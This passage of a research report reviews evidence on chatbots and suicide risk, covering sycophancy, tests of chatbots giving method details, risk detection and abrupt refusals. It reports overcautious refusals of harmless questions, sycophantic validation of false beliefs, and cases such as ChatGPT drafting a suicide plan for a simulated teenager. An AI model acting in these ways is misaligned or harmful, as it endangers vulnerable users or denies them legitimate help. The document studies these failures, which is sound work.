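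The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot affirmed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, than those whose chatbot disapproved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in a 2025 preprint that they chose fairly minor conflicts to limit distress.

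These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot humbling people. Later results make this more likely. In a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the personas.

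The main effect of a sycophantic chatbot may therefore be to leave a belief uncorrected rather than to strengthen it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which tested people on problem-solving tasks, a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of its users' wrong beliefs towards neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic one did. Van Orden and colleagues think the belief that one is a burden is usually mistaken. If they are right, leaving it uncorrected could still matter a great deal. If Daniel spends an evening with a chatbot that never questions this belief, he loses a chance to have it corrected, even if he ends up no more convinced of it.

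Agreement could do more damage over many conversations if users mistake it for evidence. Suppose Daniel starts out thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that his sister would be better off without him. If he assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when he's right as when he's wrong, he should double the odds each time it agrees. After three agreeing replies, the odds would be 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies aren't evidence, and his estimate should still be 20%.

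*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Even users who reason perfectly from the evidence they think they have can become confident in something false. This happens much less often to users who know the chatbot may be sycophantic, because they can notice the pattern and discount it, but sycophancy still generally misleads them more often than a chatbot's ordinary errors do. The simulations show that this can happen in principle, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people.

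In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. In principle, this dissatisfaction could contribute to the first route, because people who find conversations with friends disappointing have another reason to take their worries to a chatbot.

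None of these experiments measured whether participants felt like a burden, and none specifically recruited people with suicidal thoughts. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit from AI as other participants, but more exposure (by 0.57 standard deviations) to replies that normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged contact with others or reinforced unfounded beliefs. They may have either received worse replies or raised subjects on which bad replies are more likely. The survey relied on participants' memories of the past year, so it can't separate these explanations.

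### AI and peer replies to suicidal posts

A direct way to look for the second route is to give a chatbot messages from people who feel like a burden and read its replies. For *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) collected 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a moderated Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts seek peer support. Software compared each post with phrases typical of the theory's components. It labelled a post as expressing perceived burdensomeness if it was close enough, on average, to phrases about self-hate and about being a liability.

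By this method, 13.7% of posts expressed thwarted belongingness, 5.8% perceived burdensomeness and 3.3% capability for suicide. These figures depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold, so they don't show how many of the writers felt like burdens. About 2.5% of posts received all three labels, or 44% of the burdensomeness posts and 18% of the belongingness posts. Posts about being a burden in this forum therefore often expressed the other two components as well, although a post by someone very distressed may simply resemble every list of phrases.

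Shimgekar and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reply to 2,000 of the posts and compared its replies with those of forum members. Given only the post, the model wrote replies averaging 235 words, while forum members averaged 55. Its replies were more formal, stayed closer to the content of the post and resembled one another far more than the forum members' replies did. Forum members more often told stories from their own lives. On an automated measure of empathy, the model scored slightly lower than forum members, but it matched them when the researchers told it which of the theory's components the post expressed and what supportive replies have in common.

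Psychologists on the research team also reviewed the model's replies to 200 posts and found none that explicitly reinforced suicidal ideation or validated a distorted belief. By contrast, some human peers who commented on the highest-risk posts were deeply pessimistic, and one wrote that life was not worth it.

The psychologists mostly criticized generic or tone-deaf replies. When people wrote that therapy had failed them, the model often recommended professional help anyway. In one reply, the model wrote that "our minds can sometimes trick us into believing things that aren't true", which the reviewers thought could sound dismissive. The fault in that reply is that it disputes the belief without acknowledging the feeling, whereas the fault in Daniel's case was endorsing the belief.

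This is evidence against the simplest version of the second route, in which a chatbot readily agrees that someone is a burden. But the model replied only once to each post, so the study could not detect agreement that builds up over a long conversation. Studies of longer chat logs have found replies that validate harmful beliefs. The people who wrote the posts never saw the replies, so the study also can't show whether the replies would have made anyone feel like less of a burden.

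No study located so far measures perceived burdensomeness before and after people use a chatbot. The questionnaire Köskün used measures it with only five questions, so researchers could easily add them to a trial like the three-week one. It would be unethical to assign suicidal people to a chatbot designed to agree that they are burdens. But researchers could compare an ordinary chatbot with one that encourages users to check their fears with someone they trust, and see whether the second chatbot's users come to feel like less of a burden.

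## Harmful information and capability for self-harm

### How a reply could raise capability

Loneliness and feeling like a burden affect whether Daniel wants to die, while capability for suicide affects whether he could act on that wish. A chatbot could most easily increase that capability by supplying practical knowledge, including how to access means of suicide, which it can do in seconds.

A suicidal person may know enough to attempt suicide but be too ambivalent or exhausted to plan it, and this can keep them alive. A chatbot could remove that obstacle without telling them anything new, by organising what they already know into a plan or drafting a farewell letter.

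A chatbot's reply could also make death less frightening by describing it as peaceful, familiar or admirable. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots tested supported the idea. The paper suggests that these chatbots failed to recognise a euphemism for suicide, but a girl who meant it would still have read the reply as approval. It is not known whether such replies reduce the fear of death.

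A chatbot could also gradually increase a user's capability for suicide by making self-injury seem safe. If the user then injures themselves repeatedly, their tolerance of pain may rise over the following months, even if neither they nor the chatbot ever mentioned suicide.

### How a conversation differs from a web search

Much of the dangerous information a chatbot could give is already on the web, so the added risk depends on how much the chatbot tells the user beyond what they would have found anyway.

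A chatbot can tailor its answer to everything the user has told it, whereas a search returns pages written for a general audience, leaving the user to compare them and work out what applies. The chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, and often suggests them. Its answer appears without a surrounding web page, so the user doesn't see who wrote the information, what other sources say or how other readers responded.

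Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, thinks these differences make chatbots more dangerous than search engines. He argues that a chatbot can combine information into a plan for one individual, who may see the chatbot as a trusted companion (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*). Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, thinks the danger lies in a chatbot giving the information in an encouraging tone (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis. AI Gave Them Harmful Advice*).

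The opinion that a chatbot makes harmful information more dangerous than a web search does rests on assumptions about users. It assumes that people find a tailored answer easier to act on, that they trust it more, and that some of them would have given up on a search. But a conversation could also be safer than a search, because a chatbot can ask why a user wants to know something, and some web forums encourage suicide more openly than a chatbot is likely to. Researchers could test the assumptions about users by giving people the same harmless health advice through a chatbot or a page of search results and comparing how much they remember, believe and act on.

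### Evidence from media reporting

Studies of news coverage provide the best-known evidence that information about suicide, and the way it is portrayed, can affect suicide rates. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) pooled such studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide. When the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. Reporting on suicide in general showed no clear association with suicide rates.

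The 30% figure is more relevant to chatbots because it suggests that details about method have an effect beyond the news of the death. However, a report that names a method both informs readers about it and tells them that a famous person chose it, and the figure doesn't separate these two effects. Most of these studies also compare death rates before and after the coverage, so they can't show whether the people who died had seen it.

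Some media coverage of suicide may protect people. In a 2010 study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but not acted on it. They named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who abandons a plan to die when shown an alternative. Randomised trials have since found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduce suicidal ideation in vulnerable people. Chatbots could tell such stories, but they seem to offer little proven help of any kind. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues review, only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based suicide prevention content.

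The World Health Organization's safe-messaging guidance advises against detailed descriptions of suicide methods and emphasises referral to crisis resources. Its advice to journalists also warns against presenting suicide as a solution to problems. These recommendations closely match the concerns about chatbots, but newspapers and chatbots reach people differently. A newspaper describes a method to many readers who never asked about it, and its report of a celebrity's death may make suicide seem more acceptable to all of them. A chatbot's reply doesn't report a celebrity's death, and its only reader asked the question and is probably more likely than the average newspaper reader to be suicidal. The media research is therefore a good reason for chatbots to withhold details of methods, but the 13% and 30% figures can't be used to estimate how much harm a chatbot's reply would do.

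### The RAND question tests

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have tested how often chatbots give potentially dangerous information. Ryan McBain and colleagues published the first of these tests in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide, ranging from requests for national statistics to requests for lethal detail. Three psychiatrists and ten psychologists rated each question from very low to very high risk. The ratings reflected how likely someone was to use the answer to enable a suicide rather than for another purpose, according to *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* in Psychiatric News.

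According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times in October 2024, collecting 9,000 replies in all. They counted a reply as a direct answer if it gave the specific information or guidance requested. None of the models directly answered a very-high-risk question. Between the extremes, the replies had little relation to the clinicians' risk ratings, and ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions but 73% of low-risk ones. Gemini rarely answered any question about suicide, including harmless ones about statistics. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that Gemini's odds of giving a direct answer were 0.09 times ChatGPT's, while Claude's were 2.01 times ChatGPT's.

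A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, calls this test the most methodologically robust of the studies it covers on how well chatbots match clinical benchmarks. But all three models are now obsolete, and the researchers tested them through the developers' programming interfaces instead of the apps most people use.

For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues put the same 30 questions to newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in March 2026. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its public web app and 100 times through the programming interface that developers use, which produced 30,000 replies. An AI model classified the replies, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 289 of 300 sampled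 replies.

| Clinicians' risk rating | Questions | Direct answers in apps | Direct answers through developer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Medium | 10 | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| Low | 5 | 98.0% | almost 100% |
| Very low | 4 | 99.1% | 100% |

The models distinguished between levels of risk much better than the 2024 models had. They answered nearly all the harmless questions and gave direct answers less often as the risk rose. But the apps still directly answered almost half of the high-risk questions. Through developer access, the models directly answered about a quarter of the very-high-risk questions, while the 2024 models had directly answered none of them.

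Of the 138 direct answers that the apps gave to very-high-risk questions, 125 were to a single question about lethality. The apps answered the other five questions directly in only 13 of 2,500 attempts, or about 0.5%. The overall rate of 4.6% therefore reflects one gap in otherwise consistent refusals, which may be easier for developers to fix than a general weakness.

### Why a direct answer can be right

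A direct answer can be helpful. When someone writes that they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a direct answer might give a crisis line's number and encourage them to tell someone they trust. Grok's app gave no direct answers in 200 attempts at two questions of this kind, although the same model answered them every time through developer access. The app's lack of direct answers to these questions was a failure to help, so fewer direct answers don't always mean that a chatbot is safer.

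People sometimes ask about dangers for good reasons. Safety planning, in which a clinician and a suicidal person prepare for a future crisis, includes limiting access to lethal means. If Daniel's sister were worried about him, she would need to know what to remove from the flat. A student or journalist might ask a similar question. The chatbot usually can't tell who is asking, so the clinicians' ratings are judgements about how people would typically use the answer.

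The label also applies regardless of the answer's content. One high-risk question came from someone who felt out of options and asked whether suicide could be justified. The apps answered directly in 95 of 500 attempts, and the models accessed through developer tools did so in 285 of 500. A direct answer might have been a gentle "no" or a philosophical argument for "yes", which could have opposite effects on how the person feels about dying.

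Cantor and colleagues consider questions about lethality the main safety concern. Chatbots answered these questions directly in 23.9% of attempts through the apps and 47.7% through developer access. The researchers also found that 67.5% of direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions mentioned a crisis service or mental health professional. A referral is worth including, but it doesn't remove the dangerous information from the answer.

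A low rate of direct answers to high-risk questions can be misleading, because a chatbot can achieve it by answering hardly any questions directly. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by the company that sells the mental health chatbot Ash, tested Ash and three versions of GPT-5 on the RAND questions. Ash gave no direct answers to high-risk questions, whereas the GPT-5 models answered between 34% and 79% of them. But Ash also directly answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, which mostly ask for public statistics. Answering so few may suit a product built for therapy.

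### Apps and developer access

The size of the gap between developer access and the apps depends on how it is measured. One measure is the odds of a direct answer, which is the number of direct answers divided by the number of other replies. For very-high-risk questions, the odds were 0.33 through developer access (743 direct answers to 2,257 other replies) and 0.048 through the apps (138 to 2,862), so they were about 6.8 times higher through developer access. For high-risk questions, they were about 4.3 times higher (2,002 to 498, against 1,209 to 1,291).

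The rate of direct answers to high-risk questions rose from 48.4% to 80.1%, which made a direct answer about 1.7 times as likely. The odds ratio is higher, at 4.3, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common.

Cantor and colleagues think the gap comes largely from safeguards in the apps, such as message screening and hidden instructions to the model, but they couldn't tell which of these mattered. Anthropic and xAI publish the instructions they give Claude and Grok in their apps, but OpenAI and Meta don't.

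Whether the app or developer access was more cautious also varied between companies. Claude gave no direct answers to very-high-risk questions in 600 attempts through its app, but gave 289 through developer access. ChatGPT gave 35 direct answers through its app and one through developer access. Across all 30 questions, Gemini also gave slightly more direct answers through its app than through developer access.

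Cantor and colleagues illustrate the risk in products that lack an app's safeguards with the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a video game character whose developer never planned for such a conversation. However, they tested developer access without any added instructions, and they expect that products with their own instructions would usually fall between the two sets of results.

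The test used single messages in English, so it can't show whether a chatbot would help someone move from a question to a plan over a longer conversation. It also measured only what the chatbots wrote, and no one in crisis read the replies, so it can't show whether a direct answer would have increased anyone's capability for suicide.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate test

*Fake Friend*, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in August 2025, tested ChatGPT on topics that included suicide planning. Researchers opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds. One was a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, another had concerns about eating, and the third was interested in drugs and alcohol. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and held conversations of up to two hours through the app, which then ran on GPT-4o. They also accepted some of ChatGPT's suggestions for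 what to discuss next.

In the girl's conversation, ChatGPT gave advice on "safe" self-injury within two minutes, and after a little over an hour it had produced a suicide plan and farewell letters. O'Brien and Ortutay write that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the group's conversations. The review found that ChatGPT usually warned against risky behaviour and often gave helpful information such as a crisis line, but then provided detailed and personalised plans.

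The group also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through developer access and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, or 53%. This widely quoted figure covers all three subjects, and Zuromski and colleagues report 44% for the prompts about suicide and self-harm. Of the harmful replies, 47% offered a follow-up, such as a more personalised version of the answer. Such offers, which a web page can't make, could draw a user further into planning.

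The group's researchers counted a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The procedure is reasonable, but the definition is broad, and the group chose both the prompts and the standard while campaigning for tighter regulation. Many prompts asked outright for dangerous material, while others were mild, such as one about foods that relieve stress. The 53% therefore measures how ChatGPT handled a deliberately difficult set of requests, not how often teenagers receive harmful replies. The prompts sent through developer access also weren't linked to the invented teenagers' accounts, so in most cases nothing indicated to ChatGPT that it was answering a child.

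OpenAI did not directly address the findings. It said that conversations can begin harmlessly and move to sensitive topics, and that it was developing better ways to detect distress. Stamatis and colleagues criticize tests like this one more generally, arguing that small sets of prompts written by researchers may not reflect the indirect and idiosyncratic ways people express distress.

In contrast to Cantor and colleagues' overall result, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found ChatGPT less cautious in the app than through developer access. It gave a harmful reply to 45 of the 60 prompts in the app, but to only 36 through developer access, even with 20 attempts per prompt. The group suspects that hidden instructions in the app made the model more compliant. But the app conversations also contained earlier messages and further attempts after refusals, either of which could explain the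 difference. Zuromski and colleagues' review confirms that reframing a request can weaken a chatbot's refusal.

When Stamatis and colleagues repeated the suicide and self-harm prompts on later models through developer access, they judged 12% of GPT-5's replies harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. The company has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose chatbots do badly, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5. Direct answers to the very-high-risk RAND questions rose and fell in a similar way. GPT-5 gave none, GPT-5.1 directly answered about 14%, mostly because of a single question, and GPT-5.2 directly answered 0.2%. A safety result for one version of a chatbot may therefore not hold after the next update.

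## Missed and underestimated risk

Daniel may need an answer, a question or a hotline number, depending on how much danger he is in. He may not tell the chatbot about that danger, so it has to detect signs of risk, assess how serious the risk is, and respond in proportion.

Suppose Daniel asks how to cancel his phone contract and adds that he won't need it after this month. A chatbot that misses the second half of the message will explain the cancellation fee. One that notices it but underestimates the risk might say he sounds a bit low and suggest a walk. One that overestimates the risk might tell him to call an ambulance, when he may just be moving abroad. All three replies are miscalibrated, meaning they are out of proportion to the risk he has shown. A calibrated reply would ask what happens at the end of the month and, unless his answer is reassuring, whether he is thinking of ending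 his life.

Readers can't tell from a bland reply alone whether the chatbot missed the risk or noticed it and handled it badly, so some researchers have asked models to rate the risk directly.

### Rating risk on request

The earliest tests used written case descriptions, as Elyoseph and Levkovich did in their March 2023 experiment on loneliness and burdensomeness. Later that year they repeated the experiment with newer versions of ChatGPT, which are now outdated themselves. *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023) reports that ChatGPT-4 rated suicidal ideation higher than the professionals did in every version of the case, by about half a standard deviation on average, while ChatGPT-3.5's ratings were close to the professionals'.

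These studies measured agreement with professionals, not accuracy. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites evidence that predictions of suicidal behaviour from known risk factors alone are only slightly better than chance.

The review also describes a 2025 study by Lauderdale and colleagues that used cases of military veterans. As a group, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases as less serious than clinicians did, and the least acute as more serious. Ratings clustered in the middle make it hard to tell who needs help first. GPT-4o also recommended hospital for every veteran, so its recommendations did not distinguish between them at all. In the RAND question tests, the 2024 models also struggled with intermediate risk, though the 2026 models separated the risk levels much better.

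### When the risk is explicit

Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 chatbots with messages that were hard to misread. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers based the messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common clinical tool for assessing suicide risk. The messages progressed from feeling very depressed to being about to act. According to Scienceline, 24 of the chatbots were mental health products and five were general-purpose, including ChatGPT and Gemini. None responded adequately. The researchers graded 15 as marginal, meaning the response fell short but was unlikely to worsen the risk, and 14 as inadequate.

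A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still fall short, because the researchers also checked whether it gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and stated its own limits. Most chatbots gave American numbers by default. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only just over half gave the right number, Wroclaw Medical University reports. A wrong number could be disastrous for someone in Poland, but it doesn't show that the chatbot missed the danger.

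### Indirect wording

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), published in JMIR Mental Health in June 2026, tested a much wider range of messages. The researchers drew 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and sent each one three times to five models. GPT-4o mini then acted as a model judge, a language model that grades another model's replies against a rubric. It first sorted the messages by type of crisis, then scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

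| Model | Harmful replies to suicidal ideation | Harmful replies to self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The judge classed 380 of the messages as suicidal ideation, and each model gave 1,140 replies to them. GPT-5 nano's rate therefore represents four harmful replies, and Grok 4 Fast's rate represents 73.

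All five models had trouble with messages that hinted at a crisis or asked for information without giving a reason. In one message, the writer said they had drafted a farewell letter and asked for a checklist of everything else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o mini replied with advice on leaving a job, including an exit interview. But when asked to classify the same message, it chose the label suicidal ideation. The model could detect the risk when instructed to look for it, which is a good reason to run a separate check on each message instead of relying on the model that writes the reply.

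Grok 4 Fast often failed differently, giving a brief caution and then the dangerous details anyway. The caution suggests that the model detected some risk but responded to it badly.

Experts do not always agree on the risk in these messages. Four experts who classified a sample of 206 messages agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o mini's classifications matched the experts' slightly better than the experts' matched one another's. It was less reliable at scoring replies, coming within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two human raters. It also graded its own replies, but gave them the lowest average score of the five models, so there is no sign of bias towards its own replies.

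A more serious limitation is that each model was given one message with no earlier conversation. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to chatbots at the end of 2026. In another study, which Zuromski and colleagues review, researchers wrote messages that only implied a risk of suicide, and chatbots responded inappropriately to them at least 20% of the time. Many messages in the larger dataset were more direct.

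### Noticing a hint without asking about it

A chatbot that notices a hint of suicidal thinking can ask the user what they meant. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated safety test that includes whether chatbots ask. The name stands for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health. Most of the team works for Spring Health, an American mental health company. A language model plays a user with a set level of risk and a set degree of openness about it. A model judge then grades the chatbot on whether it detects possible risk, asks directly about it, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of AI.

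In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the judge's ratings with those of six clinicians on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. On a scale similar to kappa, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. Even in this group, the most common disagreement was between one clinician who saw best practice and another who saw a high potential for harm.

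Clinicians reported that a chatbot had failed to react to a sign of risk in only 1.5% of their ratings. But in 53.3%, they reported that it had not clearly established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Some of the simulated users were at no risk, so the rate among those at risk must be higher. A chatbot that doesn't ask has to infer the level of risk from hints, which may explain much of the trouble with intermediate cases.

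The 1.5% figure may not hold for people who are guarded about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' judgments of how openly the simulated users disclosed risk matched the users' instructions only 36.5% of the time, so the test did not reliably produce the guarded users it was meant to include. The clinicians also found the users' writing style only somewhat realistic, partly because it was repetitive.

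### Signs spread over several messages

Daniel might mention on Monday that he can't sleep, on Wednesday that he has given his guitar away, and on Friday that he wants to cancel his phone contract. Each message has an innocent explanation, so a detector that scores them separately might not flag any of them, though a friend who heard all three would probably worry.

Zuromski and colleagues describe tests by Common Sense Media in which adults posed as teenagers and scattered warning signs across a conversation. The chatbots had become much better at responding to direct statements of suicidal intent but still struggled to connect the scattered signs. This matters most for adolescents, who often disclose indirectly and a little at a time. Yet none of the evaluations in the review examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Nearly all used English, and most used wording meant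 for the general population. The VERA-MH validation had no simulated users under 18.

Companies and nonprofits have since tested newer models in longer exchanges. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test for which the company Mpathic built 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns with help from 50 licensed clinicians. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk well, but almost all struggled with subtler signals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on such conversations, so it benefits from finding problems it can help fix.

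Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. The simulations covered psychosis and mania as well as suicidal ideation, and Transluce used anonymised patterns from real chats, supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic, to make the simulated users more lifelike. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Like the request for a checklist, these messages present the risk as part of a task. Many replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the material, so they would pass a test that only checks for a hotline number.

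### Warm replies that experts reject

Models also tend to overrate how appropriate replies to suicidal people are. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain et al., 2025) compared three models' ratings of possible replies with those of expert suicidologists. The replies responded to 24 scenarios in which someone discloses depression and suicidal thoughts, taken from a questionnaire that researchers also use to assess crisis workers and counsellors.

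The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that all three models rated the replies too favourably, by an average of 0.61 to 0.86 points on a seven-point scale. Their overall scores measure distance from the experts, so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36.65) still did better than many trained professionals, and ChatGPT-4o (45.71) did about as well as master's-level counsellors. Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.52) was close to school staff who had not yet had suicide intervention training.

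Zuromski and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that models overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, even when experts thought them clinically inappropriate. If Daniel wrote that nobody would care whether he lived or died, a chatbot might reply that this sounds unbearably painful and that it will always be there for him. That reply is kind, but the chatbot hasn't found out whether he is in danger or brought in anyone else to help.

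Developers use models to rate replies during training, and researchers use them as judges in safety tests. A model's misjudgments can therefore matter even if its own replies are good. If a judge scores warmth above clinical substance, training could encourage warm but clinically weak replies, and a safety test with a similar judge would miss them.

A detailed rubric seems to limit the problem. In the VERA-MH validation, the main judge, GPT-4o, was harsher than the clinicians' majority view as often as it was more lenient. Its rubric covered specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked about suicidal thoughts, which makes tone less likely to affect the grade. Even so, the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tried identified only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

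### Detection in real conversations

Some older tests no longer distinguish between current models. Stamatis and colleagues repeated two of them, one of blatantly unsafe requests and the other of attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and every current model they tried scored close to 100%. Their preprint, first posted in January 2026 by the company that makes the chatbot Ash, also examines 20,000 real conversations with Ash from users who agreed to share their data for research.

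The chatbot Ash can offer crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier scans users' messages and can display a banner. To find what the classifier had missed, researchers ran a model judge on each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of them. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the other three involved self-injury. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for different levels of risk. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

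Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a very low rate, but the count leaves out any conversation the judge failed to flag. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. With so few cases, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54%. The result also doesn't show whether the users called anyone or felt better.

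Clinicians in the study also had to review many false alarms. At first, they reviewed a conversation if the judge had flagged it in at least one of its four readings. Of the 276 conversations they received from September 2025, 231 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The clinicians could not keep up, so the company required three flags out of four for the December batch. The clinicians then received 68 conversations, of which 33 were false alarms.

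### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms become a larger problem when fewer users are at risk. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT, a figure Bentley and colleagues also cite. That is 0.15% of 800 million weekly users. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the people showing these signs (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are fairly optimistic assumptions.

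The detector would flag 1.14 million of the 1.2 million people at risk and miss 60,000. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people. About one flag in eight would be correct, even though the detector would be wrong about only 1% of users.

A detector typically scores each user, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. The table compares the example with a lower and a higher threshold, again using assumed error rates.

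| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People at risk missed | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 95% | 12,000 | 39.9 million | 1 in 35 |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 60,000 | 8.0 million | 1 in 8 |
| Higher | 80% | 99.9% | 240,000 | 0.8 million | just over 1 in 2 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting would reach another 48,000 people at risk but add 32 million wrong flags, or about 670 for each additional person reached. Raising it would avoid 7.2 million wrong flags but miss another 180,000 people at risk.

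The judge in the Ash study had error rates similar to those in the middle row. In the random sample, it wrongly flagged five of the 594 conversations without suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and six of its 11 flags were right. The proportion of correct flags was this high because about 1% of Ash conversations contained such content. If only 0.15% had, the same error rates would have meant that about 15% of its flags were right.

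Some of the 8 million wrongly flagged users would be in distress but have no plan to end their lives, and they might welcome being asked how they are. The right threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. An unnecessary question takes a user a few seconds to answer, whereas sending an ambulance to someone who is safe could frighten them and make them less willing to confide in anyone again. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for asking a question and a much higher one for involving other people.

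Asking also provides new evidence. Suppose the chatbot asked all 9.1 million flagged users in the middle row whether they were thinking of ending their lives, and 70% of those at risk and 1% of the others said yes. That would be about 798,000 people at risk and 80,000 others, so about nine in ten of those who said yes would be at risk. The remaining 342,000 people at risk would have said no, so a chatbot should not treat a denial as proof that someone is safe.

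## Refusals and abrupt referrals to crisis lines

A chatbot that correctly recognises a user's suicide risk could still harm them by responding too cautiously. Suppose Daniel has been writing to a chatbot for an hour about his job and his sister, and its replies have been warm. Then he types that he doesn't want to be alive any more, which he has never told anyone. The chatbot replies that it can't continue the conversation and that he should call a crisis line. He feels ashamed, takes the reply as confirmation that nobody will listen, and closes the app. The next day his sister asks how he is, and he hides his suicidal thoughts from her by saying he's fine.

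Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning harm caused by the safety measure rather than the original problem. They compare it to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which professional ethics treats as abandonment. Such a reply could deepen what the interpersonal theory calls thwarted belongingness, and someone who already feels like a burden might conclude that they are a burden even to a machine.

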